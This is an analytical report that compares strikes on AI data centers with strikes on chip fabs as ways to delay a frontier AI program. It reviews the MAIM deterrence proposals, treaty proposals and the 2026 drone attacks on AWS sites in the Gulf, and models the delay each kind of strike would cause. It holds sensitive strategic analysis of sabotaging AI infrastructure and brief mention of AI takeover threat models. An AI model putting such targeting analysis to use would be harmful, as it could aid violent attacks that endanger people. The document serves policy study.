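# Striking AI Data Centers Versus Striking Chip Plants: How Far Each Would Delay a Frontier AI Program

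## Why data centers and chip plants are different targets

A frontier AI program is an effort by a company or a state to build AI at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. It needs AI chips, which are processors built to train and run large AI models, so it depends on both the data centers that house its existing chips and the plants that make new ones. Since 2023, several writers on AI policy have argued that governments should be ready to use force against a program they consider dangerous, or have predicted that governments will do so. Their proposals mostly concern data centers and treat chip plants mainly as something to monitor, although losing a plant would also slow a program, in a different way and at a different time.

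### From wafer to data center

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Google design an AI chip's circuits with specialized software. Most chip designers own no factory, so they send the layout to a manufacturer. The manufacturer's factory, called a fab, builds the circuits up in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and other machines then add or remove material along that pattern. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that produce it. According to MacroPolo, an archived think-tank site on China's economy, each of these machines costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build.

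A processor from the fab becomes a finished AI chip when advanced packaging joins it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply HBM in quantity. Other firms mount the finished chips in servers. A data center operator then installs the servers and connects them to power, cooling and a network that lets thousands of chips work on one job. That job is either training, which produces a new model, or inference, which runs an existing one.

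*Semiconductor Supply Chain*, an undated online guide by You On AI, puts chip production at three months and more than 1,000 steps. If packaging, testing, server assembly and installation take about as long again, a blank wafer becomes a working server in roughly half a year, though this is only a rough estimate. At any moment, a good deal of computing power is therefore still in production. Epoch AI's *AI chip components*, a dataset from a research group that tracks AI hardware, includes some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that were unfinished at the end of September 2025. The fab had finished their processors, but the packaging plants had not yet added the memory.

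The AI chip supply chain is narrower than those of most industries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and that probably only two or three plants supported the generation of technology that most AI chips then used. It adds that China has its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. A new plant takes four years and costs $20–40 billion, according to You On AI's guide.

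### Stock and flow

Data centers hold the stock, which is the set of AI chips already installed and working, measured by their combined computing power. Chip plants produce the flow, which is the computing power that newly made chips add each month.

Suppose a program has 100 units of computing power and receives 5 more each month. If an attack on its data centers destroys 20 units, work on those chips stops the same day and the program has 80 units left. If deliveries continue and the owner has somewhere to install the new chips, the program is back at 100 units after four months.

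Now suppose that the fabs stop for a year instead and lose the wafers inside them. On the day of the attack, the program still has its 100 units and can finish whatever it was training. Processors that have already left the fab continue through packaging and assembly, so deliveries go on for about three months and bring the stock to 115 before they stop. The fabs restart in month 12, but the first new servers don't start work until month 18, when an undisturbed program would have had 190 units. The program therefore loses 15 months of deliveries from a 12-month stoppage. The example leaves out the growth of deliveries and the retirement of old chips, which greatly affect the size of the delay but not the order in which the effects arrive.

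Scher and colleagues describe the life cycle of an AI chip as "only a few years", so if a program received no new chips for that long, its stock would shrink as old chips were retired. They propose that a treaty restrict manufacturing equipment more strictly than chips because, in their view, chip sales affect a country's AI capacity for a relatively short time, whereas a country that acquires chip factories can keep producing chips for many years.

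The existing stock of chips matters even if new production will soon dwarf it. Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection to their plan to track down existing chips by arguing that the danger comes from the absolute number of chips outside anyone's control, which does not shrink because others have more. The same reasoning applies to strikes, because a program that already has enough chips to train a dangerous model doesn't need the ones made next year.

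Researchers could still make progress with the chips they had if deliveries stopped. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms and data have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. A strike on either kind of site would affect computing power, which is only one of the things a program needs.

### Where the idea of a strike comes from

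Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea to a wide public in a March 2023 article for TIME. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their largest systems for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little, because he expects that an AI much smarter than humans, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone on Earth. He called for governments to ban large training runs indefinitely and worldwide, close all large clusters of GPUs (the most common type of AI chip), and set a falling limit on the computing power anyone may use in training, with no exception for governments or militaries. His only proposal about chip production was that governments should track all GPUs sold, and the article does not propose closing or attacking chip plants.

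Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement builds a GPU cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war in doing so. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. He rejected that reading in notes he added two days later. He meant the risk that a nuclear-armed country would retaliate after a conventional attack, and he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the allied states to announce their intention well in advance, so that no one would build a cluster believing they would back down. He also conceded that treaties normally bind only their signatories and that a threat against non-signatories would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

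The second proposal starts from rivalry between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. They define superintelligence as AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival could use such a system to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone else. They therefore expect states to threaten sabotage, from covertly spoiling a training run to physically disabling AI infrastructure. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. The paper both predicts this standoff and recommends steps to make it more stable.

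Chip production has a smaller place in this argument. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that rivals could disrupt a frontier program because data centers are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware "for months or years". The last reason concerns the flow of new hardware, but they do not develop it. The one activity they single out as clearly warranting disruption is a fully automated cycle of AI research, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation, and that would take place inside data centers.

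The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is the most detailed of the three and the only one to treat production at length. Article V would require states to move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. One stated reason for gathering the chips is to make them easier for other parties to monitor and, if necessary, disable. Article VI would require monitoring of chip production from the fab and the memory plant onward, halt production wherever monitoring proved impossible, and permit a limit on annual output so that no party could build up the capacity for a sudden breakout.

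Article XII of the draft treaty permits the use of force, which it calls protective actions. A party could act on credible evidence that someone is carrying out, or is about to carry out, work aimed at superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The measures include cyber operations, the seizure of chip clusters, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and the physical disablement of "specific facilities or assets directly enabling AI development". Except in emergencies, sanctions and diplomacy must come first. The acting state must publish its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop, and the treaty's executive council, led by the United States and China, reviews each action afterwards. It is unclear whether the phrase about facilities covers a fab. Violations of Article VI are among the grounds for action, so a secret chip plant that served a superintelligence project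 would seem to qualify. But a plant that makes chips for many customers enables AI development much less directly than a data center carrying out a forbidden training run, and any action must be necessary and proportionate.

Scher and colleagues also considered and rejected a harsher plan, in which governments would decommission both the existing chips and the supply chain. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to develop superintelligence. They preferred to let chips and factories keep operating under inspection because they think inspection can work and existing AI services are worth keeping.

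### The dispute over using force at all

Critics worry most about escalation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. They also doubted that it would deter, because a state that gives up its program under threat loses about as much as it would in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope that no attack comes. In a later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy adds that a government may read a limited attack on its AI infrastructure as the start of a much larger one, because that infrastructure is closely tied to the country's economic and military power.

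Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage in response is self-defense. They say the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM. To lower that danger, they recommend agreed steps of escalation that start well below military force, talks about what each side will not tolerate, and enough openness for each side to see what the other is doing. A rival that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down anyway.

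I think this reply is more convincing about where the danger comes from than about what an attack would achieve. States may well be tempted to strike whatever anyone advises, but that doesn't mean a strike would make them safer. If Rehman and colleagues are right that the threat may fail to deter, its value depends on how much delay a strike would cause.

Another worry is that a government will misread a rival's progress and attack too early, as Rehman and colleagues warn. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that nuclear deterrence rests on a clear red line, the nuclear attack itself, and that AI development has no line as clear. A state can enlarge its data centers and training runs gradually, without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), likewise found that the scheme fails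 the usual conditions for stable deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis also argued that automated AI research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without defining "sufficiently destructive", and no rival has tried to find the threshold. This example gives the argument some support, but an attack that blacks out a country is much easier to recognize than a gradual advance in research.

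The disagreement about speed affects the choice of target. If the decisive phase lasts weeks, losing a chip plant comes too late to affect it, and only the loss of working chips could matter. If there are several years of warning, the supply of new chips becomes important, because most of the chips a program will use at the end of that time do not exist yet.

Other critics would rather not rely on force. Export controls can restrict the sale of chips and manufacturing equipment, and inspectors can check how a data center uses its chips. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the AI ecosystem to be resilient enough that an attack would achieve little, which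 would weaken the temptation to attack. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that states' growing fear of losing control of superintelligence gives them a self-interested reason to adopt a mutual moratorium, but concedes that the lack of ways to verify an agreement could stand in the way.

Hendrycks and Khoja had already argued in 2025 that deterrence can lead to inspections, because states will not hurry to build verification without a strong reason and the prospect of sabotage gives them one. Yudkowsky argues more bluntly in his notes to the TIME article that any law or treaty ultimately rests on force and that its advocates should be open about the consequences. Both arguments allow milder means to be tried first, as Scher and colleagues require. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Frelinger and Mueller about resilience, however. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening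 their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, since a project that nobody can stop invites panic, while Frelinger and Mueller expect projects that can survive an attack to improve safety.

Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of all three premises holding. The figure is a personal judgment, and Delaney notes that the premises are not fully independent, because China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back. The six-month threshold is useful because it ties the forecast to a length of delay, which depends on what the attacker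 destroys.

### Five points of comparison

An attacker who reaches only a few of many sites removes only a small share of the computing power. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably still are. They consider it unclear whether those with 1,000 are, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The stock of chips can therefore be spread over many places, with some loss of efficiency, whereas advanced chips are made in far fewer plants.

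Hardening means protecting a site so that it survives attack, for example with burial, thick structures or air defense. Delaney notes that a determined state might move its AI work into hardened underground data centers or spread training over many sites, but that either would take a lot of time and money. For chip plants, dispersal is more expensive than hardening because each new fab costs so much.

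Collateral damage includes deaths, injuries, and the loss of goods and services unrelated to a frontier program. Scher and colleagues believe that states could shut down data centers with little collateral damage, though they acknowledge that many data centers are near cities and that AI chips often share a building with ordinary computers. Delaney suggests that those who favor MAIM should want data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. The economic damage from striking a chip plant depends on what the plant makes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer*, HBM and advanced packaging are used almost exclusively for AI, while the most advanced processor wafers also go into smartphones and other goods.

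Location matters because a target may be in a third country, neither the attacker nor the owner of the AI program. Striking it would mean attacking that country, and perhaps its allies. American programs in particular depend on chips from Taiwan and South Korea. A program may also rent computing power in data centers abroad.

Delay can be measured in two ways. Recovery time is how long the stock takes to return to its level just before the strike. Lag is how many months behind a program is, at a given moment, compared with where it would have been without the strike. In the invented example above, the stoppage at the fabs has a recovery time of zero because the stock never falls below 100, but by month 18 the program has only the 115 units it would otherwise have had in month 3, a lag of fifteen months. Published figures for delay rarely distinguish the two measures. Hendrycks and Khoja use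 "months or years" for how long states could block a supply chain, while Scher and colleagues assume that both the chips and the means of making them are gone when they give a figure of a decade or more. Neither figure gives the delay from losing only the chips or only the means of making them.

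## How to calculate the delay from each kind of loss

The example program with 100 units of computing power received 5 more units every month, but real deliveries of AI chips grow quickly. This growth makes destroyed chips easier to replace, because the plants soon produce more than an attack destroyed, but it makes lost production harder to make up, because the stock of chips would have multiplied during the months without production.

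### The model

Suppose that a program's stock grows by the same percentage every month. If S₀ is the stock on the day of an attack and g is the monthly growth rate, the undisturbed stock after t months is

S₀·e^(gt)

where e is the constant 2.718. The doubling time, in which the stock doubles at its current rate of growth, is ln 2/g, where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.69. Over t months the plants deliver S₀(e^(gt) − 1), the difference between the later stock and the present one.

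An attack on data centers destroys a share d of the stock while production continues. The program keeps the rest and receives the same deliveries as before, which gives it

S₀(e^(gt) − d)

The stock returns to S₀ when e^(gt) equals 1 + d, so the recovery time is ln(1 + d)/g. A program that loses everything recovers in one doubling time, and one that loses half recovers in 0.58 of a doubling time. Recovering from the smaller loss takes more than half as long because deliveries are smallest at the start.

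The lag after t months is −ln(1 − d·e^(−gt))/g. At recovery, the program has the stock it had on the day of the attack, so the lag equals the recovery time. The lag keeps shrinking after that, because the shortfall in computing power stays fixed at dS₀ while the stock grows.

An attack on production works differently. If deliveries stop for R months and then resume at their old level and growth rate, the stock stays at S₀ until month R and afterwards equals

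S₀·e^(g(t − R))

This is the undisturbed curve shifted R months later. The lag grows by one month each month until it reaches R, and then stays there, even though the recovery time is zero.

If an attacker hits both the data centers and the chip plants, the program can't replace its lost chips until the plants restart, so the recovery time becomes R + ln(1 + d)/g.

### A worked example

Epoch AI published the newest measurement of the doubling time in October 2026. It found that the computing power new chips add each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. This is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

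This measures the flow, but the formulas use the growth rate of the stock. The two rates are equal when growth is steady, but when the flow's growth slows, the stock grows faster than the flow for a while. Epoch AI's other estimates fit that pattern. Total capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, a doubling time of seven months. The newest estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, from November 2026, shows capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year, a doubling time of just under nine months. Nine months is therefore a reasonable value for the present, though this is a worldwide figure and a single company may grow faster.

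With a nine-month doubling time, a program that loses half its chips recovers in 5.3 months, and one that loses all of them recovers in nine months. The table shows a program's computing power when the starting stock is 100 and a production stop lasts 24 months.

| Months after the attack | No attack | Half of data centers lost | All data centers lost | Production stopped | All data centers lost and production stopped |
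|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 159 | 109 | 59 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 252 | 202 | 152 | 100 | 0 |
| 24 | 635 | 585 | 535 | 100 | 0 |
| 36 | 1,600 | 1,550 | 1,500 | 252 | 152 |

The program is 6.6 months behind its undisturbed path one year after losing every data center, and 2.2 months behind after two years. After the production stop, it is 12 months behind at the end of the first year and 24 months behind from the end of the second year onward. If it suffers both losses, its stock returns to 100 in month 33.

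The curves for the two attacks cross at ln(1 + d)/g, when the stock damaged by the data center strike grows back to S₀. From then on, the production stop leaves the program with a smaller stock. The crossing comes at month 5.3 if the strike destroys half the chips and month 9 if it destroys all of them, assuming the plants are still idle then. If the plants stop for only three months, it takes about 20 months for the production stop to become more damaging than the loss of every data center.

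Training a model takes a certain amount of computation, so the total done since the attack may matter more than the number of chips working on a given day. By that measure the curves cross later, at about month 10 if half the chips are gone and month 16 if all of them are, because the total still reflects the work lost while chips were missing.

### Inventories and old chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, but that data centers were running only 12 to 16 million. The rest were waiting for delivery, installation or power. If such deliveries continued for three months after an attack on fabs, as in the earlier example, the stock would rise from 100 to 126 before leveling off. For a total loss of data centers, the curves would then cross at month 10.6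 instead of month 9.

A pipeline like this postpones the effect of a stoppage but does not shorten it, because the plants have to refill the pipeline when they restart. R is therefore the number of months without deliveries (15 in the earlier example), not the number of months the fabs are idle.

A real reserve would help more. If a government has set aside finished chips worth m months of deliveries, the lag at restart is R − m instead of R. Like damage to data centers, the benefit then fades because it is a fixed number of chips in a growing stock. Reserves are expensive because newer chips soon outclass them. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) nevertheless expects that states might stockpile chips if they foresaw a ban. Fear of an attack on production would give them a similar reason.

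Retiring old chips causes a modest loss unless chips are short-lived. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, because recent shipments make up most of the total. That reasoning depends on growth, which ends when production stops, but the stock is still young on that day. With a nine-month doubling time, chips more than three years old then supply only about 6 percent of the computing power. If every chip lasts exactly five years, the program loses 5 percent of its stock to retirement during a two-year stoppage. The loss rises to 14 percent if chips last four years and 36 percent if they last three. How long AI chips last is disputed.

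The effects of a strike on data centers also end once the destroyed chips would have been retired as too old to use.

### Partial losses and the level of production after a restart

If an attack stops a share f of production for R months and the surviving plants keep growing as before, the lasting lag is −ln(1 − f + f·e^(−gR))/g. Stopping half of production for 24 months then causes a lag of 7 months, less than the 12 that a proportional estimate would give, because at this rate of growth the surviving half passes the old total output after nine months. Stopping 90 percent causes a lag of 18 months. Partial losses also move the point at which the curves cross, to ln(1 + d/f)/g. If half of production survives, then for the first 14 months the loss of all data centers does more damage than the loss of production.

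The lag after a complete stoppage is permanent only because we assume that production restarts at its old level. This is plausible if owners must replace the lost machines before they can expand, since the machines' suppliers have limited output. However, during the stoppage, companies would continue to design better chips, and other firms would continue to build new plants.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs* article notes that AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If computing power per wafer improves at the same rate and designers keep working during a 24-month stoppage, the plants restart with output about 1.7 times as high as before, and the lasting lag is about 17 months. In the extreme case, production jumps to the level it would have reached without an attack, and a year after the restart the program is only about five months behind. The lag therefore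 depends on how much of the industry's expansion stops with the plant, as well as on how long the plant stays idle.

### Buildings and power

In the model, the program installs new chips as fast as they arrive, which is reasonable if halls for them had already been prepared and survive the attack. Otherwise, the chips wait in storage. If suitable halls with power become available after B months and the program then installs its backlog quickly, the recovery time is the longer of B and ln(1 + d)/g. For example, after a total loss, with a nine-month doubling time and a six-month construction delay, the recovery time is still nine months, although the program has no working chips for the first six.

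Installation can be quick. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs* article, the cloud company CoreWeave reported a gap of about three months between chip delivery and paid use in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of that year. Buildings and electricity are harder to add quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the power capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, close to the growth rate of chip deliveries. Builders seem to be keeping up with deliveries, but this doesn't show that they have enough spare space for a large backlog.

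After an attack on chip plants, the program is short of chips rather than data centers. Construction can continue while no chips arrive, so data halls and power are ready when the plants restart.

### Taking over surviving chips

A frontier program uses only part of the computing power in its country, although the calculations so far have treated the two as equal. The program can rent the rest or have a government requisition it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs* article estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and research in fields such as biology and robotics. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of all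 AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025.

Let u be the share of the country's chips that a program uses. If an attack destroys no more than 1 − u of the country's chips, enough survive to replace all those the program had, and the program is delayed only by the time it needs to move to them. If a program uses 15 percent of the country's chips, an attacker would have to destroy more than 85 percent of the total to delay it any longer.

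Even losing every chip in the country delays such a program by only 1.8 months if it receives all new deliveries. It needs chips equal to only 15 percent of the old stock, and the plants supply that many in ln(1 + u)/g. Other users wait much longer because the program gets the new chips first.

Takeover also weakens an attack on production. A program that has a share u of the national stock and grows at the same monthly rate g can stay on its planned path for ln(1/u)/g months by absorbing other users' chips. With a 15 percent share, this is about 25 months, longer than the 24-month stoppage. A program that planned to quadruple its computing power every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, would run out of chips to absorb after about 16 months.

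How long a move takes is uncertain. Companies already rent out whole sites. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If the chips are running and suit the program's software, the move might take weeks. It would take longer if engineers had to adapt the software to another make of chip. Scattered small clusters may be unsuitable for a large training run, which needs many chips on a fast network. A government would also need the legal power to take chips from unwilling companies, and it would have to be willing to cut off those companies' customers.

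Frontier developers are also using up this spare capacity. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading companies start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. They reach 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. A program that already uses most of its country's chips has few left to take over, so its delay is close to that in the simple model.

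### What survives either attack

A trained model is a file of numerical weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training produces many copies because developers spread the model across many chips and save it repeatedly. Barnett calls the verified deletion of weights an unsolved problem even when the owner cooperates, and an attacker would have even less reason to believe that every copy was gone.

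Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training, but a few GPUs can run it. An attack on data centers could therefore sharply reduce the number of copies running without eliminating the capability. Attackers also cannot eliminate some near-frontier models, because their developers have published the weights. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index matches the score of the best closed model from six or seven months earlier.

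Most of the program's staff would also still be there, with their knowledge of how they built the last model. They would go on finding ways to do more with less computation. Estimates of the speed of this algorithmic progress vary widely:

- About threefold a year, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), which starts from the falling price of running models and removes the effects of competition and better hardware.
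- Twofold to sixfold a year, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which relies on a 2024 study.
- About tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, as a best guess by Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.
- About sixtyfold a year, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, for the cost of matching a level that some model has already reached.

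Ho includes improvements in data and in the later stages of training, which helps explain the higher figure. The MIRI estimate is most relevant to programs following the frontier and may not apply to one trying to go beyond everyone else.

Effective compute is the stock multiplied by the efficiency with which researchers use it. If efficiency grows at rate a, a production stop of R months delays effective compute by only R·g/(g + a). The 24-month stop then causes a delay of 11 months if efficiency triples each year and 7 months if it grows tenfold. Efficiency growth also speeds recovery from data center losses. With efficiency tripling each year, a program that loses every chip regains its old effective compute in about six months instead of nine.

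These lower figures assume that algorithms improve at the same speed with fewer chips, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the gains it measures between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If most progress is of this kind, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find fewer gains, and the lag from the production stop would be closer to the full 24 months.

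But the evidence for this is thin. As Ho points out, the study extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude, and capabilities improved over the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data explains that improvement more easily. The production stop probably sets capability back by less than 24 months, but nobody can yet say how much less. Barnett similarly concludes that a treaty meant to hold back AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well as chips.

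### How soon the feared system is expected

With the nine-month doubling time, attacking data centers removes more computing power than attacking chip production if the program would build the feared system within about five to nine months. Attacking chip production removes more if the program would finish well after that.

Forecasts made in late 2026 fall on both sides of that line. They changed sharply after a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls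 to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then moved their forecasts forward. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate of the current speedup, gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

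These dates fall between two and about eighteen months after December 2026. If the date is February 2027, losing chip production would take effect far too late to matter. If it is the middle of 2028, losing production would matter more than losing data centers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) surveys reactions to METR's study and shows how widely opinions differ. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others remain skeptical. On Patel's date, production would be the more important target.

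Full automation of research might not lead straight to superintelligence. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that millions of virtual researchers could be slowed by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results. If so, chips not yet made would still matter after the first automated researcher arrives.

Automation also increases how much a program slows down when it loses data centers, because AI researchers can't run without chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments contribute equally to new algorithms. In that model, a program with only human researchers that loses half its chips keeps about 71 percent (the square root of one half) of its research speed. If AI does nearly all the work, the same loss halves both labor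 and experiments, and research runs at about half speed.

A production stop has no such immediate effect. The automated researchers keep all their chips and can keep looking for better algorithms. Cotra estimates that software must already be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to explain a doubling in the pace of overall progress. If threefold annual progress speeds up by a factor of 2.5, it becomes almost sixteenfold, and the 24-month production stop delays effective compute by only about six months. Automation therefore weakens the case for striking production even apart from the timing, because more of the research runs on existing chips.

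### How far to trust computing power as a measure

All these calculations use computing power as a measure of progress, and there are good reasons to doubt its accuracy. Epoch AI counts chips by the operations per second listed in their specifications, but real performance also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. When Epoch AI took both into account, the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. At the faster rate, capacity doubles in about five and a half months. A program that lost every data center would regain its old capacity to run agents in that time instead of nine months, and the lasting harm from a stop in production would sooner outweigh the harm from losing the data centers.

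Knowing how much computing power a program has also reveals little about how the program uses it. A company may use its chips to serve customers or do research, and it can quickly shift chips between the two after an attack. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, so anyone who tracked only the company's chips would have missed the most important change in its pace.

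Computing power is still a better measure for this purpose than the alternatives. Benchmarks measure what a model can already do, and results on those with clear answers may not predict performance on harder work. Algorithmic progress is hard to observe from outside, and estimates of its rate differ by a factor of twenty. Outsiders can count chips fairly accurately, and both experiments and automated researchers need them. The formulas are therefore most reliable for comparing hardware losses and least reliable for predicting when a program will reach a particular capability.

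## Data centers damaged by attack and fire

In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's leading cloud provider. This was possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centers in wartime, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The sites served banks, businesses and government offices, and Iran was not trying to stop a frontier AI program. Still, the strikes and two large accidental fires help show how long a damaged data center stays out of use and what its customers lose in the meantime.

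### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones. The zones in a region are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another, close enough to exchange data almost without delay (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). A fire or power cut should therefore disable only one zone, and the others can take over its work. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain each have one region.

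On March 1, Amazon reported that "objects" had struck a data center in the UAE and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that around 60 services had failed. Amazon then confirmed that drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE and that another drone had landed close to a site in Bahrain. Its notices, which Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces, describe structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Two of the three UAE zones were barely usable. Customers in both regions had trouble with rented servers, file storage, databases and the console used to manage them.

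Amazon seems to have lost few machines at first. JBizNews' *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes* describes an internal company document that listed 19 racks as offline after the attacks. A rack is a cabinet that holds servers, and a large data center can contain thousands of racks.

Even so, Amazon's repair forecasts kept getting longer. On March 2, it expected the work in Bahrain to take at least a day. At the end of April, it warned of several more months of disruption, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) put full recovery at nearly half a year. On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company was still working on the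 other two UAE zones and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. One of those two zones had been running normally just after the March strikes.

Further attacks explain part of the slippage. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported a new disruption on March 24. The loss of a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said in early April that it had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's data center there, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*.

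On July 21, the Guard again announced that it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, this time with cruise missiles. Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) noted that nobody could independently verify the claim. Three days later, the Guard said it had destroyed the remaining building, according to RIA Novosti's *В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026). The claims may all be true, since AWS has three sites in Bahrain. But the region had been offline since April, so the July strikes can't have interrupted much service even if they hit.

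Customers recovered much faster than the buildings did. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing company, moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight. By September, Amazon said that most UAE customers had restored their operations elsewhere, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Amazon also waived its March charges in the two regions, worth an estimated $150 million.

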